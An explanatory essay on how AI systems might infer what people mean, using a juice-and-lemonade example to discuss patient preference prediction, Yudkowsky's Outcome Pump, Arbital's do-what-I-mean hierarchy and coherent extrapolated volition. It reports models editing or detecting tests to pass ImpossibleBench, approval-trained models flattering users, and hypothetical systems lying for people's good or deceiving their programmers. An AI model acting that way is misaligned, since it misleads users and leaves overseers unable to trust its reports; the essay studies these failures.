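A computer model may predict what someone would want better than their husband or wife can. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from the kind of information in health records, and a third that added more about the person's own preferences. They trained the models on part of the data and tested them on the rest, rotating which part they used for testing. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the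 participants' partners.

The comparison with partners matters most because it concerns the same people and the same question. The gap between 70.6 per cent and the older review's 68 per cent means little, since the review covered many different treatments. A model that is wrong about resuscitation nearly three times in ten is still a poor basis for a decision if there is anyone to ask. Even so, it is remarkable that the demographic model predicted better than partners did, though it used far less information about each person than their partner had.

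*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) recounts the debate over an earlier proposal to predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that this would fail to respect the patient as an individual, even if the predictions were accurate. Earp and colleagues would instead train a language model on material by or about the patient, so that it could imitate that person's preferences. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, but as grounds for optimism they cite a study that used interviews to personalise a language model. They say it predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, which is close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart. People's inconsistency limits any predictor, since some have no single stable answer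 to predict.

Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can check a prediction about the patients who matter most, those who have lost capacity. These patients can't confirm it at the time, some die, and those who recover may not want what they wanted before, especially if the illness has changed them. The best available test is to put hypothetical cases to people who can still answer, as Shalowitz's studies did, and also question patients shortly before they lose capacity. The helper with the lemonade can find out within a minute whether the guess is right by asking the friend in the next room.

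Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for personalised models. If a patient's messages and posts contain relevant evidence about what they wanted, the family and doctors can read it themselves, in context. If they contain none, the model will still produce something plausible, but it will at best reflect what similar people want. Similarly, if the friend has left a note saying "lemonade will do", you should read the note, and if they haven't, generating one in their style won't help.

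The dilemma is too strict, because evidence can be scattered over thousands of messages, none of which settles the question alone, and a model might combine it better than a tired relative at a bedside. But Marchegiani is right that a confident answer in the patient's own style is dangerous when the evidence is thin, since a family would find it hard to tell from a well-supported one.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) studied what people want from such a system. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, they asked 15 participants in four workshops to train an AI agent as their proxy for future medical decisions. They sorted the participants' coping strategies and requested features by how much autonomy each gave the agent and how much control it left to people. A study this small is useful for finding design ideas, but it doesn't measure how accurately the agent would predict people's decisions.

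Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that avoids much of the difficulty. The model could draft an advance directive, the document in which people set out their wishes for future treatment, while the person is still well enough to read it. The person could then correct any mistakes and approve the rest, so a doctor who later followed the document would be acting on something the patient had agreed to.

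## Why the distinction matters for AI systems

Someone who sends a friend to the kitchen for juice doesn't need to tell them not to steal a carton from the flat next door or take one out of the bin, because people mostly share a sense of what is out of the question. Designers of AI systems can't count on a system sharing that sense. It may defeat the purpose of a request by following only the words, or do something nobody asked for by acting on a guess about the purpose.

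### Getting exactly what you specified

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and the machine keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If outcome x has ordinary probability p(x) and reset probability r(x), the chance that x is what finally happens is proportional to

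p(x) × (1 − r(x)).

If heads has a 99 per cent chance of a reset and tails a 1 per cent chance, a fair coin lands tails 99 times in 100.

In Yudkowsky's example, the user is in a wheelchair and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so he shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Both outcomes meet the specification, but a human rescuer wouldn't consider either.

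The same thing can happen with a drink if you make a reset less likely the closer some orange juice gets to your friend. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a neighbour drops by and leaves a carton on the table, a metre away, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that a juice lorry crashes through the wall and drenches your friend. If the visit escapes a reset one time in a million and the crash one time in a thousand, the crash goes from a hundred times less likely than the visit to ten times more likely. Because the chance of a reset keeps falling however close the juice gets, the Pump favours the most extreme way of bringing it close.

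Adding prohibitions doesn't solve the problem, because the user can't foresee every outcome that needs one. He wants his mother to be alive, unburned, free of trauma and in touch with her family. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather both lived. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

That conclusion is reasonable for a device that can search every physically possible future, but too strong for machines in general. A kettle is safe without any morality, and Yudkowsky sets aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". How the user states the goal also matters. If you ask only for a carton within reach in the next ten minutes, and every outcome that achieves this has the same chance of a reset, the neighbour's visit is again a hundred times more likely than the crash. The wish still leaves out nearly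 everything you care about, but it no longer favours outcomes in which the lorry gets closer.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as evidence that he had expected machines to find human values hard to understand. He says his point was about how much a designer must get a very capable AI to *value*, and that such a system could certainly predict what people want.

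The difference is clear in a standard model of choice. A system considers each action a, estimates the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o, and takes the action with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where U(o) is the score its design gives to the outcome. Learning more about people improves P. The system can then predict that your friend will be furious about the lorry, but that prediction affects its choice only if U gives some weight to your friend's anger.

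Better predictions can even make things worse. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and its designers have made any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely, presumably so that the Pump would avoid outcomes that people regret. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him, because it is easier to stop someone from pressing a button than to give them nothing to regret.

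Telling an AI system to do what you mean helps only if its designers have already built it so that its choices depend on what people mean. A system clever enough to be dangerous can work out what the instruction means, but understanding it doesn't make the system follow it. The designers can't leave that job to the finished system, because they need its help before it exists.

This reply is stronger for today's assistants than for the Pump. Developers train language models to follow instructions as well as to interpret them, and in ordinary use the models usually do both. But developers often reward models for signs that they have served someone's intention, such as the person's approval. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who need correcting. Similarly, a household robot trained on how pleased people look when it hands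 them a glass could learn to tell them that lemonade is orange juice.

### Six levels of doing what I mean

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how much they use a model of what the user wants or believes. It is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more. Arbital's main example is a request to cure someone's cancer. The orange juice request works at every level too:

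1. *No understanding of human intentions.* The system knows the task and nothing else about what people want, so you may have to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. Asked for orange juice, it might propose the neighbour's carton or one that went off in March. You have to check every plan for every side effect.
2. *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike.* The system has a general idea of what matters to people, such as health. It plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts, and it no longer suggests sour juice. You still check its plans, but you reject fewer of them.
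3. *Do What You Know I Understood.* The system also models what you believe, and reports where its expectations differ from yours. It can tell you that you seem to expect juice in the refrigerator and there isn't any.
4. *Do What I Know I Mean.* The system has a psychological model of your preferences. It guesses that you want the cancer cured because you care about the patient, and that you want the juice because you have just mowed the lawn. It can find the intended request behind the literal one, much as people did when they offered iced coffee to a customer who asked for iced tea.
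5. *Do What I Don't Know I Mean.* The system carries out some basic extrapolation and notices when a further fact might change your mind. You don't know about the lemonade, and it predicts that you would ask for it if you did.
6. *Extrapolated volition.* The system does what it thinks you would have told it to do if you were as smart as it is. It might bring lemonade, green tea or nothing, for reasons you couldn't follow.

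The juice case as Yudkowsky tells it belongs at the fifth level, where the helper extrapolates from one missing fact. At that level, Arbital advises that unless we trust the system's model a great deal, the system should warn the user rather than act on what it thinks the user would have said. A machine that follows this advice would tell the user that there is no juice but there is lemonade, while Yudkowsky's human helper brings the lemonade without asking first.

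The two are compatible, because the friend's helper risks wasting a glass, while the advice is meant for systems whose mistakes could be enormous. But the advice also suits weak systems. A system can tell you that the juice has run out with only a model of your beliefs, without knowing whether you are thirsty or baking. The report is useful even if the system would have guessed your purpose wrongly.

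Arbital similarly argues that a model of human preferences complicated enough to invent plans would be hard to train and likely to break, especially if nobody supervised all the plans. The same model may be safer if it only flags possible problems in plans from a simpler process. In the orange juice case, one part of the machine could fetch what you ask for, and another could stop it when something looks wrong but not choose a different drink.

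A detailed model of people could help a system deceive its programmers if something else in the design goes wrong. The model might also be detailed enough to count as a person, and the system could then harm that person by running it. Arbital calls this "mindcrime". Even a warning can be dangerous if it comes from a powerful extrapolation. In Arbital's example, a system tells its user that a much smarter version of him would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asks whether he finds that a valid argument.

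### When a better guesser gets less checking

Arbital also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which a system is right so often that its users stop checking it. They might stop at 99 per cent accuracy, although safety would require 99.999999 per cent.

A more accurate machine can lead to more bad outcomes if its user checks its plans less carefully. In an invented example, one machine misreads 10 per cent of requests. Its user knows this, checks every plan and catches 95 per cent of the mistakes, so 5 requests in 1,000 go wrong. A better machine misreads only 1 per cent, but its user has grown careless and catches only 20 per cent of the mistakes, so 8 requests in 1,000 go wrong. The difference between Arbital's two percentages is also larger than it looks. At twenty requests a day, a user would meet a mistake every five days at the lower accuracy and once in about 14,000 years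 at the higher.

Constant questions can also make people complacent, because people who must approve every glass of juice soon approve everything without looking. Designers should still weigh the expected harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking. But a question no longer protects anyone once people answer it automatically, so designers should save questions for cases where a wrong guess would matter.

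Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system designed to consult the people who direct it. They give it a series of limited orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort, and it can question them before and during a task. The article suggests that such a system might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own, partly because describing one task is simpler than describing everything that matters. The drawback is that whoever gives the orders keeps a great deal of power for as long as the system runs.

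In the comments, a critic proposes a variation that isolates the lemonade question. He starts with a safe system that consults a human at certain points, then imagines a copy that consults the human only occasionally. The rest of the time, the copy predicts the human's answer and acts as though it had received it. The critic argues that this copy will fail catastrophically only if its predictions are wrong or the original would have failed anyway. He doubts that wrong predictions would be disastrous, because a competent predictor won't predict that the human would give an order that obviously gets them killed. He also thinks that asking a human about every important decision would soon become impractical.

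The reply is that a system can correctly predict that you would approve a plan, and the plan can still kill you. A system that searches hard for plans you would approve may find one you would approve by mistake, such as a poisonous drink that looks and smells like lemonade and matches it on any description you would think to ask for. Asking you would not prevent this, since you would say yes. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to searching for approval than to predicting it, and a system that asks still needs some limit on how it chooses the plans it presents. The critic also points out that human oversight takes time, which remains a serious problem for any system that works much faster than people do.

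### Inferring preferences from mistaken people

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a 2016 paper by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, puts part of the juice problem in mathematical form. Many programs at the time inferred what people wanted by assuming that they chose roughly the best way to get it. Such a program will mistake a choice caused by a false belief for a preference. Evans and colleagues instead modelled people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and inferred their beliefs, weaknesses and preferences together.

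Suppose a robot thinks your friend is equally likely to prefer juice or lemonade. The refrigerator contains only lemonade, and the robot sees your friend walk past the tap and open the refrigerator. A friend who knows what is inside would do this with probability 0.9 if they prefer lemonade and 0.1 if they prefer juice. By Bayes' rule, the robot should then be 90 per cent sure that your friend prefers lemonade.

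Now suppose there is an even chance that your friend wrongly believes the refrigerator holds juice and no lemonade, in which case the probabilities swap. Someone who prefers juice and someone who prefers lemonade would then each open the door with probability 0.5, so the robot learns nothing about your friend's taste from the walk. The walk could be strong evidence or none, depending on what the robot assumes your friend believes. Because the robot can't see that belief, it would learn more by asking than by watching ten more walks.

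In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something people care about.

Suppose 80 of your friend's 100 requests name the drink they would actually want. An obedient robot gets 80 right. Another robot overrides 10 of the requests. If its model of your friend's preferences is good, it corrects 9 mistakes and wrongly overrides one good request, so it gets 88 right. If its model leaves out your friend's dislike of fizzy drinks, perhaps only 3 of the 10 were mistakes, and it gets 76 right. The robot may be unable to tell these cases apart, because it is confident in both. Milli and colleagues studied how a robot might detect that its model was wrong, and suggested that robots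 should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

In practice, developers of language models mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. They collected people's judgements of which of two answers was better and trained models to produce answers that people would prefer. False beliefs were still a problem, because people who are wrong about something tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, a remedy that closely resembles the lemonade case. They consider this a real but partial improvement, since people's existing beliefs can still influence their answers. They would rather judge factual accuracy against the world than against anyone's preferences.

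### What developers ask for and what agents do

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to people's underlying goals while respecting their right to make their own decisions. If Claude won't do all of a task, it may suggest another way to reach the goal, but Anthropic does not want it to do something other than what the person requested unless they ask. Claude may also simply report that it can't see how to do a task as specified. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly asks its models to follow explicit instructions and reasonably address implied intent without overstepping. Since September 2025, it has also asked them to stay within an agreed scope when acting on their own, and to limit and report side effects.

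Both companies' instructions favour offering the lemonade over bringing it unasked. They leave room for judgement about small details, which is necessary because almost every request is incomplete. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable and doesn't say where they live. A model could guess the country from the language of the question or the earlier conversation, but Kazeev and Phan think asking is best.

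Tests suggest that models have not always behaved this way. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave AI agents programming tasks with important details missing. The agents did considerably better when they asked a simulated user questions, but they had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, comes closer to the case of the empty refrigerator. They changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No program could satisfy both, so an agent that passed the tests must have departed from the instructions. Leading models often passed anyway, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. This is like filling an empty juice carton with lemonade and putting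 it back on the shelf. Models did this less when they could stop and report the conflict to a human. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and neither study included a harmless substitute that the user would have welcomed.

Judging agents by results would discourage some of this behaviour, but a system rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to lie to people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan point out that people often do better with a false belief, as when too much confidence in a treatment makes them stick to it. In the kitchen, such a system might pour your friend a sugar-free drink and call it lemonade. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on how a system may pursue good outcomes, rather than as one good to weigh against others. The system can still choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, and it can decline if nothing honest will work. This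 explains why mislabelling the drink is wrong even if your friend never finds out and is healthier for it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The systems discussed so far help one person with one request. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for a far more powerful AI that acts without waiting for orders. Arbital describes it roughly as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things.

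Extrapolated volition is a theory of what "right" means, whereas CEV is a proposal for what kind of AI to build. Someone could reject the theory and still think CEV is the best available goal for such an AI, or accept the theory and think CEV is too dangerous to try.

In his 2004 version, Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". He doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, because people improve partly by dealing with one another. He also doesn't want to go by simple majority, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

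Arbital explains the idea with another juice example. Someone who is asked for juice by two people, but can bring only one kind, should bring one that isn't poisonous and that both like. If there is none, they should find one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide whose favourite to bring. On larger questions, the AI should not interfere in whatever people would still disagree about. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a paperclip maximiser but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the maximiser and let them choose their own pizza.

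The main argument for CEV starts with the question of what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligence. According to Arbital, if they had given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. We think that would have been a terrible mistake, and people a thousand years from now may think the same about giving it ours. So we shouldn't fix today's values, even good ones such as liberal democracy, in a machine that could enforce them forever.

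Arbital proposes that the Greeks could have described which changes of mind count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. They couldn't simply tell the machine to do what is right, because they would have had to say how to work that out. They also couldn't tell it to adopt whatever people would believe in a thousand years, because the machine would influence those beliefs, and without the machine people might have wrecked their own minds by then.

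This is a strong argument against fixing a list of values permanently, but it doesn't show that extrapolation is the only alternative. The Greeks could also have built a machine with limited powers and kept the ability to change its orders, so that their descendants could correct their mistakes in the usual way. Arbital's own plan begins like this. It treats CEV as far too hard for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

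The Greeks would also have had to decide whether to look at the machine's answer before letting it act. If they looked, they might have been horrified by a future without glorious deaths and cancelled it, but if they didn't, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person see the result and say only "proceed" or "stop". That would limit how far the programmers could tamper with the answer, but the person's judgement would still reflect the values that CEV is supposed to improve on.

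### How cautious CEV would be

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal let distance and spread weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning, and it included other safeguards. Blocking a narrow range of bad futures would take less agreement than steering humanity into one particular future. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. A household robot built this way that found the refrigerator empty would come back and ask before considering birch sap.

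But later in the same document, Yudkowsky makes some of these safeguards optional. He had come to see CEV as a way to ask humanity what kind of system it wants, not as a permanent world government. He worried that if every change required wide agreement, humanity could never replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. So he reclassified the rules about agreement and influence as features that people might choose for a pleasant world. They could be part of the starting design only if they didn't hinder improving it. Readers who like CEV for its caution are relying partly on rules that Yudkowsky no longer thought essential.

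How the system combines people's wishes matters too. One suggestion is that extrapolated people should bargain, and that if they fail to agree, a lottery should make one of them dictator. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the future the others want would be good. If the good future is worth 1 to the others, the lottery is worth

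0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The lottery is worse than getting nothing for the other 99 per cent, so they would hand over the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this starting point for bargaining. He adds that anyone who might overlook the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

Arbital also considers the possibility that most people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial slaves. It suggests letting the project's contributors veto such a result. The system would then try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. This means the contributors might have to judge CEV's result by their own values.

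### Critics and alternatives

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences, whether actual or idealised, are the wrong target. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A waiter who is out of orange juice should offer an alternative, not charge the customer for lemonade they didn't order, because that is how waiters should behave. He doesn't need to predict what the customer would want after hearing every argument. Because the standards depend on the role, the same guess about what someone wants may justify a friend in acting but not a waiter.

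In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative AI* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues also start from social expectations. They argue that what counts as appropriate depends on the situation and the community, and that people learn it partly from how others react to their behaviour. Opening the last bottle of lemonade may be fine for a guest in some homes but rude in others. A helper needs to know which kind of home it is in, and can't learn that by extrapolating from human nature in general.

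Both approaches suit everyday assistants better than CEV does, because people can state a role or a custom, check whether a system has followed it and complain if it hasn't. But a machine that learned the roles and customs considered appropriate in Sparta would have learned to admire death in battle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the people a role affects would have to agree to it, which would have given the Spartans' slaves a say. Kazeev and Phan object that the agreement may endorse bad values if the people negotiating it hold them.

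Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They call CEV a precursor of their view but don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. They also focus on the systems that many people are building and using now, not on one superintelligence. To avoid paternalism, they would let users and communities decide which goals a system should serve. A system may steer someone towards their own long-term goals if they have authorised it, but the developer shouldn't define those goals for them.

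If your friend has told the machine, "When I ask for juice after eight, talk me into water," it has permission to try, but the manufacturer's decision that everyone should drink more water doesn't give it that permission. The distinction is useful because it depends on something the person has done, but it doesn't settle what the machine should do when your friend gave the instruction in January and shouts for juice in June. It also doesn't protect people who choose a system because it flatters them, unless someone else is allowed to decide that they chose badly.

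Kazeev and Phan object that CEV's only standard of correctness is what people would want, so it depends on solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would require every system to be competent, accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law, and let it adapt to different values only within those requirements. They argue that these qualities make almost any goal easier to reach, and that CEV already includes accuracy and competence because it imagines people knowing more and thinking faster. But CEV does not guarantee honesty, because a CEV system would tell kind lies if idealised humanity approved of them. A system that met Kazeev and Phan's requirements would not.

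Their proposal is more practical because people can test for accuracy and honesty today, whereas nobody can run CEV. But their argument for honesty supports a general policy better than a rule with no exceptions. If honesty matters because it helps people reach their goals, the proposal needs a further reason to require honesty when a lie would help more. That reason could be that a system allowed to judge such cases would too often judge them wrongly, which is much like Yudkowsky's reason for not letting people extrapolate their friends too far.

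Their requirements also leave the question about the Greeks unanswered. An accurate, competent, honest and law-abiding machine could have helped Sparta plan its wars while telling every soldier the truth about his chances.
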